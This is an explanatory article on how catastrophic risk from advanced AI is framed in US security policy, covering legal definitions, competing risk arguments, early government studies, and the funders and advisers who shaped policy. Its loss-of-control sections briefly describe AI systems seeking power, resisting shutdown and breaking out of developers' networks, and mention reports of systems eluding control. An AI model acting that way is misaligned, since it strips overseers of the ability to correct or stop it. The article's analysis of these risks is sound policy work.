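# How catastrophic risk from advanced AI is framed in US national security debate

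## What counts as a catastrophic AI risk in US security policy?

In US security policy, a catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause, or help people cause, sudden harm large enough to overwhelm a nation or the world. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Some people who warn of catastrophe mean an engineered epidemic or a crippled power grid, while others mean the end of humanity.

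Warnings of catastrophic AI risk began to enter US defence and security policy around 2017 and had reached the president by 2026. That September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Donald Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", a label that some experts find more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

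### The definition in law

Congress defined catastrophic risk in law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Two Republican senators, Rob Portman and John Cornyn, and two Democrats, Gary Peters and Maggie Hassan, had sponsored a stand-alone version, which did not pass the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

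Philosophers usually define existential catastrophe more broadly than Congress does. Nick Bostrom, whose work prompted much of the academic research, included both human extinction and any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. If people survived forever under a tyranny, or under machines they could not remove, that would therefore be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition but not by Congress's. Most writers on AI risk use Bostrom's definition.

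The Act covers AI under "emerging technologies" but does not name it among its examples of threats, which include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of all these dangers with about sixteen sets of officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must report to four committees of Congress within a year and every ten years after that.

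The two agencies turned to RAND, a research organisation that works largely for government. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives rough rates for some natural hazards: about once in 10 million years for an asteroid strike with global effects, and about once in 15,000 years for a supervolcanic eruption. It gives no rate for AI, calling the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on future human decisions. It also found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. Its most definite finding was that AI amplifies existing dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The government's own first assessment therefore supports concern about AI, but not any particular estimate of the risk.

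### Four arguments

Four arguments recur in the US debate, and people who use the same alarming words may have quite different ones in mind.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. The key measure is uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available means.

Some people in the debate treat defeat by a rival as another kind of catastrophe. They argue that if China builds much stronger AI than the United States, it could disable American forces or dictate terms without fighting. In their view, the gravest danger is that the United States will develop AI too slowly.

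Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Those who fear it think that very capable systems may seek power and resist shutdown in pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give them. Many of these people consider human extinction a real possibility.

Military use of AI could cause a catastrophe by accident, without a malicious user or a machine with aims of its own. For example, if an AI tool in a command post misread a radar track and officers trusted it too readily, two nuclear powers could be exchanging fire before anyone checked the reading.

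Other lists divide the risks differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts about possible safeguards, giving cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control as examples of harms. Their examples did not include military accidents or losing an AI race, although both are major concerns at the Pentagon.

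### Between present harms and extinction

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, was the most careful attempt to define catastrophic AI risk for a security readership. Drexel and Withers argued that two prominent debates, one about existing harms such as bias and discrimination and the other about extinction, had drawn attention away from the dangers that security officials most needed to hear about.

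One framework sorts crises by what a state must do to cope. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, at first exceeds what the state can manage, and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

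The CNAS scale sets a lower bar for "catastrophic" than Congress did. A cyberattack that blacked out the eastern United States for two months would meet it. Such an attack would hardly set back civilisation "at the global scale", the standard Congress set, though the Act's separate term "catastrophic incident" would cover it. Most of the catastrophes US officials discuss are national in scale, as are the CNAS examples: AI-assisted biological weapons, a financial meltdown set off by automated trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons.

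CNAS gave three reasons for putting this band first. The dangers are less speculative than extinction, the capabilities behind them are closer to being available, and many are variants of problems that the government already treats as urgent. CNAS (2024) also called catastrophic risks more likely than existential ones when it announced the primer. This is nearly true by definition, since far more events could overwhelm one state than could overwhelm all of them. But it doesn't settle which deserves more effort, because someone who gives extinction even a small probability can argue that the stakes make up for the low probability.

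The upper boundary, between catastrophe and extinction, is also unclear. Willis and colleagues treat the collapse of civilisation both as a form of catastrophe and as a route to extinction, because survivors might be unable to fend off the next danger. Public debate tends to treat loss of control as an extinction risk, but the CNAS primer lists it among several technical failures that could cause a catastrophe short of extinction. The lower boundary, between catastrophe and lesser harms, is unclear too. The primer warns that AI tools can degrade public information, which was already happening in 2024, and so weaken a state's ability to handle a crisis.

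In its June 2024 primer, CNAS wrote that AI systems at the time did not yet obviously alter catastrophic risk to a significant degree in any single domain. That judgment quickly became outdated. By April 2026, Anthropic was holding back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking capabilities.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts seldom argue about a danger as a whole. They break it into parts, with a formula that the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies have long used:

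Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), applies the formula to AI. Manhattan Project veterans founded FAS in 1945, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the work. Threat covers the actors who might do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weak points in software, institutions or the people who operate a system that let those actors succeed. Consequence is the damage that follows.

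To illustrate the multiplication with invented numbers, suppose a regional power grid has a one in ten chance of a serious attack in a given year, the attack would succeed one time in five, and success would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. Halving any one factor halves the expected loss, so a government that cannot deter the attacker can get the same benefit from better defences or faster repair. FAS gives the real example of polio, where the virus still exists but vaccination reduced the risk by making people less vulnerable.

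AI can raise all three factors at once. In cyber operations, FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* describes how AI tools raise the threat by cutting the time, money and expertise that an attack requires. The tools also help attackers exploit weak systems and deceive the people who run them. A limited breach can cascade through connected networks, or a government can mistake it for the start of a war.

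FAS warns against treating the formula as a law of nature, because its three factors are not independent. Attackers adapt to defences, and the damage from one attack can inspire the next. AI adds a further difficulty, since the formula assumes that the threat is separate from whatever is vulnerable to it. In a loss of control, a weakness in the developer's own oversight turns the system into a threat, so the two terms overlap. The formula therefore suits misuse best, which may partly explain why security agencies have absorbed the misuse argument more easily than the other three.

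### Who does what

Five parts of the US government matter most.

- The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI and fights with it.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, runs the classified tests that decide whether a model counts as a dangerous hacking tool, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.
- The Commerce Department enforces export controls, the limits on selling chips and other technology abroad, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.
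- The White House issues executive orders and referees between agencies, since October 2026 partly through a body named the Super Intelligence Force, whose coordinating role Geller described in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).
- The committees of Congress write the NDAA, control budgets and question officials.

In May 2026 spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported, but it is a small office with $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has since stopped publishing its results, which led Senator Ted Budd to send a letter of inquiry (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In October the administration planned to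 move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings, ABC News reported, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most people still know it as CAISI.

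### One model under four framings

Framing means presenting an issue so that one problem, one cause and one remedy stand out over others, and it need not involve any falsehood. Mythos Preview is a useful first example because several agencies wanted the model for different reasons. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps protect American networks, did not.

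Officials who think in terms of misuse see the threat as criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services that buy access to a model, and the company that sells it as a careless supplier. They want to keep the model from attackers until defenders have had time to repair their systems, by testing models before release, checking buyers, and giving early access to those who run critical networks. Trump's executive order of June 2026 on early government access to models largely follows this reasoning.

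Officials worried about China are less concerned about the sale itself than about Chinese laboratories matching or stealing the model while American agencies are still negotiating for permission to use it. They blame Beijing and anyone at home who slows things down. They want faster military adoption, tighter export controls and a push to make the world depend on American technology. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued for the last of these in August 2026, when he said he wanted US open-source AI to win "preferential adoption by planet Earth". On the same day the White House told developers that its voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted. Officials worried about misuse see this exemption as a serious gap, because nobody can recall a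 model once others have copied it, while those worried about China see it as removing an obstacle to exports.

In the loss-of-control argument, the danger begins before a system is sold. A system that can break into other people's networks may also be able to break out of its developer's, so the harm could begin inside the company. Responsibility then falls on the developer for training a system it could not reliably direct and, in stronger versions of the argument, on the system as well. Checks on buyers would not prevent such harm. The proposed remedies are secure containment, constant monitoring, a reliable way to shut the system down and, if those fail, an end to training more capable systems.

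A specialist in military accidents would focus on what happens after the Pentagon buys a model. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models from any vendor or country. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that this agility was necessary "to survive anywhere". The accident specialist would see each switch as adding an unfamiliar component to a dangerous system. If an operation then spread past its target into a foreign state's missile-warning network, the specialist would blame the office that fielded the model before anyone understood how it fails. To reduce the risk, the specialist would recommend testing models under realistic conditions, giving officers the time and authority to overrule the software, and keeping some uses off limits.

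All four accounts could be true of the same model, but their remedies conflict. Rapid adoption leaves less time for tests, and restricted release leaves fewer American users. The accounts also favour different institutions, since defending against foreign hackers seems to be work for the NSA and dealing with a faulty product seems to be work for CAISI. The shared word "safety" hides the disagreement. As FAS observes, people in these debates use it for preventing accidents, defending against attackers and controlling misaligned systems, and they choose different tools depending on which they mean.

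## How did the idea reach US security agencies before 2023?

The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe reached US security agencies through a few studies and an expert commission, years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most of the people involved worried about unreliable weapons, stolen technology and attacks that would require less skill. They treated extinction as a side issue, and the Pentagon's scientific advisers dismissed it.

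The White House had touched on the subject in October 2016, when its science office recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, had sent the office a submission and later welcomed the outcome in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). But the recommendation concerned research funding, and the administration had three months left in office.

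### JASON on general AI

In January 2017 the Pentagon received a much more skeptical assessment from JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had sponsored the group's survey of the field, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). JASON treated AI as essential to future weapons but thought much less of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines that can perform any task a human can. It wrote that AGI was a small research area whose fame among futurists and science fiction writers was out of proportion to its success.

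JASON believed that fears of an existential threat "spring from dire predictions about one small area of research within AI". According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the scientists were also unmoved by AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. They thought it showed only that engineers could train a network to produce the right output for a given input.

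JASON blamed some of the public's alarm on the word "autonomy", which can mean either freedom of will or the ability to follow complicated rules without supervision. Existing weapons had only the second kind. In a passage quoted by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, JASON said they were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. The distinction is useful, but it addresses only the fear of machines with a will of their own, and a machine without one can still pursue a badly specified goal.

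JASON was more worried about existing AI than about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI researchers had not systematically addressed the questions engineers normally ask about a system: how reliable it is, how to find and repair its faults, and how easily an enemy can attack it. JASON also doubted that the usual ways of verifying software would work on neural networks. It called the networks "almost unknowably intricate", which meant they could fail in ways that engineers had little intuition about and even less established practice for handling. JASON saw this as a potential obstacle to military use, especially in lethal systems. It advised the Pentagon to support a new discipline of AI engineering and to keep its spending on AGI modest.

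For the study, JASON heard only unclassified briefings, largely from academics, and learned nothing about the Pentagon's own development programmes. Its advice was not binding, though Aftergood told Motherboard that Pentagon officials used such reports as a "reality check". JASON's warning about verification has held up far better than its low opinion of general AI, which soon looked mistaken because by the end of 2022 a single language model could draft essays, write computer code and answer questions on almost any subject.

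### Catastrophic risk as a goal of policy

Six months after the JASON report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed three goals for the United States: to preserve its technological lead, to support peaceful use of AI, and to manage catastrophic risks. Allen and Chan wrote the paper for Jason Matheny, who later ran RAND. Matheny was then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies.

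Allen and Chan expected AI to change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, and they looked for lessons in the history of those four technologies. They saw in the history of aviation that bans are fragile. Fear of bombing from the air led to a treaty in 1899, but governments soon abandoned restraint, and the treaty did not prevent air war in the First World War. They concluded that nobody could stop armies from using AI, so governments should aim to manage it safely.

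Allen and Chan drew a different lesson from biological weapons. As these weapons became cheaper and simpler to make, the United States moved from developing them aggressively to giving them up. A rich country with a strong conventional army gains little from a weapon that poor states and terrorists can afford, and it has much to lose if that weapon spreads. Allen and Chan therefore urged the government to consider how its own research affects the cost of attack and the balance between attack and defence. Later worries about freely downloadable models are based on the same reasoning.

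Across all four cases, they found that safety improved when the government set up organisations responsible for it and gave them money, skilled people and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to create dedicated AI safety organisations. They also recommended research on fail-safe systems, a study of which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty, and work on countering AI-generated forgeries. The US government announced an AI safety institute in 2023, but placed it in the Commerce Department.

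The inclusion of forgery among catastrophic risks suggests that people used the term loosely in 2017. Superintelligence, by contrast, does not appear in the executive summary. Allen and Chan anticipated later debates most clearly in a passage on misuse, where they warned that long hacking campaigns, which then required many skilled people, might become largely automated and easy to buy on the black market.

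The four technologies chosen for the study had all transformed warfare, so the comparison could show how governments handle such a change but not whether AI would bring one. The study also left open what to do when preserving the American lead makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Why superiority is not security

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote about that conflict in *Technology Roulette* (2018), which CNAS published. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Jeff Alstott, an IARPA programme manager, took part in the launch.

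Danzig accepted that the US military had strong reasons to want better technology than its rivals. Superior technology helps deter enemies, but deterrence works only on someone who is deciding whether to attack. It does not prevent coding errors or interactions between systems that their designers didn't foresee.

Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, Danzig expected trouble from technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. A complex system has many parts that can fail, and operators can't see the faults in an opaque one. A novel system has no record of past failures to learn from. When systems interact, a fault in one can spread to others, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten systems to 190 with twenty. Danzig predicted accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", behaviour that arises only when the parts act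 together. He called all of this "loss of control", using the phrase much more broadly than for the fear that people will be unable to stop a machine.

Danzig argued that pursuing military superiority raises the risk of losing control, and that rivals make the problem worse. In his view, new military technology almost always spreads, and the countries that copy it are likely to have lower safety standards and to spend less on meeting them. Each American advance would therefore lead to more systems, some of them less safe, that can interact with American ones.

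Pentagon officials' standard reply was that a human being would always be "in the loop" and make the final decision to use force. Danzig thought this safeguard had little and declining benefit. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) explained that commanders, pilots and missile crews learn about the battlefield mostly from screens, so the person meant to check the machine depends on it for the facts. If a program wrongly attributed a North Korean attack on the power grid to Russia, an officer could still decide whether to retaliate, but any retaliation would be against the wrong country.

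The article supported the point with accidents involving much simpler automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy, the crew did not override it in time, and both airmen died. The US Army then ordered its batteries to stop using automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood a later order and switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot died. Neither case involved machine learning, so they are evidence about tired or hurried people supervising computers rather than about AI itself, but the Pentagon was relying on that kind of supervision.

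Danzig used the outbreak of war in 1914 as an example of failures that compound one another. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation had never operated together on such a scale, and each power feared that its enemies would be ready first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals replied that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. Software might give a modern leader more options than the Kaiser had, but it might also produce plans that neither the leader nor the advisers understood.

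Danzig's remedies assumed that accidents will happen. He wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its effort from preparing for deliberate attacks to planning for unintended ones. He also wanted designers to build in ways to contain a failure and recover from it, because safeguards are very hard to add once people depend on a system. One example was an off switch like the one in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme and was set to shut down after a certain date. Most ambitiously, Danzig wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents too, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties.

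IARPA had already put some of this thinking into practice. Before starting a programme, its staff had to consider a checklist from Matheny, which Danzig reproduced. They had to consider how long a rival state, or a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources, would need to turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to consider whether the United States would regret the work if someone stole it, how foreign spies might misread it, and whether defences could be developed first. The six questions cover theft, misuse and misunderstanding between states, but not whether IARPA itself could control what it built.

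Danzig admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, and this is the weak point in his case. His argument indicates the direction of the risk but not its size, so an admiral cannot use it to decide whether a particular advantage is worth the danger. His comparison with nuclear arms control is also less encouraging than he suggested. Danzig credited arms control with helping to hold the number of nuclear powers to nine, when many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens. But he also told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easier to contain than AI because they cannot copy themselves or alter their own controlling code. Copies of a program are also much harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

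### Electricity rather than a bomb

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, thought it was misleading to compare AI to a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he called AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. The same kind of program that tags holiday photographs can sort drone video for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to automate the analysis of surveillance footage.

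Horowitz's theory of "adoption capacity" holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far it disrupts the organisations that must adopt it. If he is right, the effect of AI on military power would depend less on who invented it than on who reorganised around it. His example was the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918 but saw mainly as a platform for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare.

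He saw two possible futures. If commercial research continued to drive AI, military uses would spread quickly and nobody would keep a lead for long. If the most important uses came from secret defence research, or if only the richest countries and companies could afford the computing power, the leaders could pull further ahead. The second possibility became central to later policy. Washington's October 2022 limits on chip sales to China make sense only if computing power is a bottleneck.

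Horowitz acknowledged Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system might eliminate humanity as an unintended result of its programming, but he didn't pursue it. He thought narrow systems, built for one task, were more likely to affect armies over the next two decades, and experts disagreed widely about anything beyond that. In surveys he cited, only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. Focusing on narrow systems was reasonable in 2018, but uncertainty about timing is not evidence that the danger from superintelligence is small.

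His view is strongest as an objection to the hope that governments could control AI as they control bombs, and to the idea that one breakthrough would give a country lasting dominance. It is a much weaker objection to Danzig's argument, because when an army puts AI into everything from logistics to battle management, as armies did with electricity, errors can start in more places and spread in more ways.

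### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The 15 commissioners named in NSCAI's *Final Report* included Matheny as well as Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sold computing services to the government. In the *Preface*, the commissioners described their task as recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. That wording directed them to consider how the country could get more AI rather than whether some systems might be too dangerous to build.

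The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published a 756-page report in March 2021. It warned mainly that China could soon replace the United States as the world's leader in AI, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). To win, said Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, "we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership" (VentureBeat, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*). Some analysts disputed that there was a race, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too low to count as an arms race.

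The commission developed the first of Allen and Chan's three goals most fully. It called for large new investments in research and a bigger AI workforce, according to CRA's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021). It also called for an academy to train technologists for government. It addressed the danger of accidents with guidance on using AI in warfare, and recommended that the United States affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This was close to what Danzig had wanted. But the commissioners also urged the intelligence agencies to fully automate many of their tasks by 2030, which would leave officials more dependent on the machines they were supposed to check.

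The early studies dealt mostly with systems that governments would build or buy, and technology that enemies would steal or copy. They contained little about AI companies as a place where a catastrophe might begin, and none of Allen and Chan's eleven recommendations would have had officials test a private company's model before its release. The commission's headline warning did not concern highly capable systems escaping human control.

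## Who carried the argument into government, and who paid for it?

A small circle of security specialists brought the argument about catastrophic AI risk into government, and one foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work around them. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many members of the movement prioritize risks from AI. By October 2023, the foundation had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

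Critics see a conflict of interest. One biosecurity researcher told Politico that the funders' presence in Washington was "an epic infiltration". People in the network reply that the government badly needed technical staff and that nobody told them what to think.

### Grants to CSET and RAND

Jason Matheny, the IARPA director for whom Allen and Chan wrote their 2017 study, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. The launch grant was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and $38.9 million that August, according to Good Ventures' notice for that month. The three grants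 total about $102 million. CSET's other donors gave much less. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of March 2022 gave CSET's cyber project $3 million.

Matheny went on to run RAND. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October. Four later gifts bring the total to $32 million. The last was $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

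Matheny could spend all six gifts at his discretion. He put the October 2023 money into a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. When Open Philanthropy made the first gift, it said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Because the foundation already knew the views of the person it was backing, the grants are good evidence that money gave people who already held these views more staff, more research and a larger audience, but poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

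### Between the think tanks and the White House

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, after working at CSET and before joining RAND. Matheny also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that Matheny left the trust at the end of 2023, although Senator Ted Cruz still described Matheny as a member nine months later.

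Jeff Alstott's career resembled Matheny's. He managed research programmes on AI and biosecurity at IARPA, then worked on technology risks at the White House science office and the National Security Council, before joining RAND (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

Matheny, by then in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan, who had directed the cyber project at CSET, to help craft AI policy, according to *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, took the details of the hiring from documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government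 reimbursed it every month.

The documents show that the founder of a think tank recruited a colleague from it into the White House. They also weaken the simplest form of the accusation, because taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid Buchanan's salary.

The Examiner's larger suggestion concerned Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Buchanan then helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration urging it to keep such limits. But the letter came more than two years after the first controls of October 2022, so it doesn't show that the company had asked for them. The Examiner itself cautioned that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

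Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

### The Horizon fellows

Few congressional offices can afford an AI specialist. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began work in 2022, trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of its early fellows came from AI and biotechnology. The Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*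 that Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start the institute and Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023.

Politico brought the programme wide attention in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) retold the findings. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, on whom majority leader Chuck Schumer relied most for AI legislation, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

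Politico documented who paid the fellows and where they worked. The claim that they steered legislation is an inference, though a natural one, since their job was to advise on it. The best-known example since then is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. There is firmer evidence of interest in the subject, since Horizon's own profiles described one fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls".

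Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it improper for the programme's fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever they do in the job. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, criticised the programme's motive and effect, arguing that licences for AI developers, which Open Philanthropy's network favoured, would suit a few rich companies and shut out their rivals. Stretton's objection requires only evidence of who paid the fellows, while Raji's requires evidence that they promoted licensing and that licensing, which Congress never passed, would have had that effect.

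Horizon told the Examiner that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices decide what fellows work on. It says it does not screen applicants for ideology. The Examiner counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Levine acknowledged that Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own organisation.

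### Who drafted the 2023 order?

In December 2023 Politico published a second investigation, about the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. It reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4, on safety and security.

RAND acknowledged contributing to the order. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". After Politico's story, a spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported RAND's reply that it exists to analyse important topics and share the results. RAND has also said that Matheny personally had no role in crafting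 the order. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND who thinks effective altruism is of little help to policy, told VentureBeat, "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda". Posard thinks RAND's mix of disciplines would defeat the attempt.

Cruz took up the matter on 13 September 2024, in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz, who later worked on his own catastrophic-risk bill, was then the committee's senior Republican. He asked RAND to explain its part in the drafting, to name everyone who had worked on it, and to list its federal funding since January 2021 for work on AI or misinformation. He cited $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, which matches the foundation's own figures.

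Other parts of the letter are weaker. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, not those companies. He also presented section 4 as a plan to control speech. The section provided for labelling AI-generated content but gave officials no power to decide what Americans may publish.

Cruz's most testable claim was that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The comparison below uses section 4 of the order as published in the Federal Register (2023). The figure of 10²⁶ refers to the number of calculations in training a model, and Alstott described it as several times more than any developer had yet used.

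| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Required owners to report clusters; ordered proposed rules on identifying foreign customers; set no security standard |
| Developers must protect frontier models from theft, perhaps above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Required developers above the same threshold to report their protections, but not to have any |
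| Independent assessors must check frontier models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report their own test results; gave nobody power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour should let companies and agencies share safety problems | No counterpart |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage screening, including checks on customers |
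| Sellers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same framework, with no set length; federally funded life scientists would have to buy from sellers that follow it |

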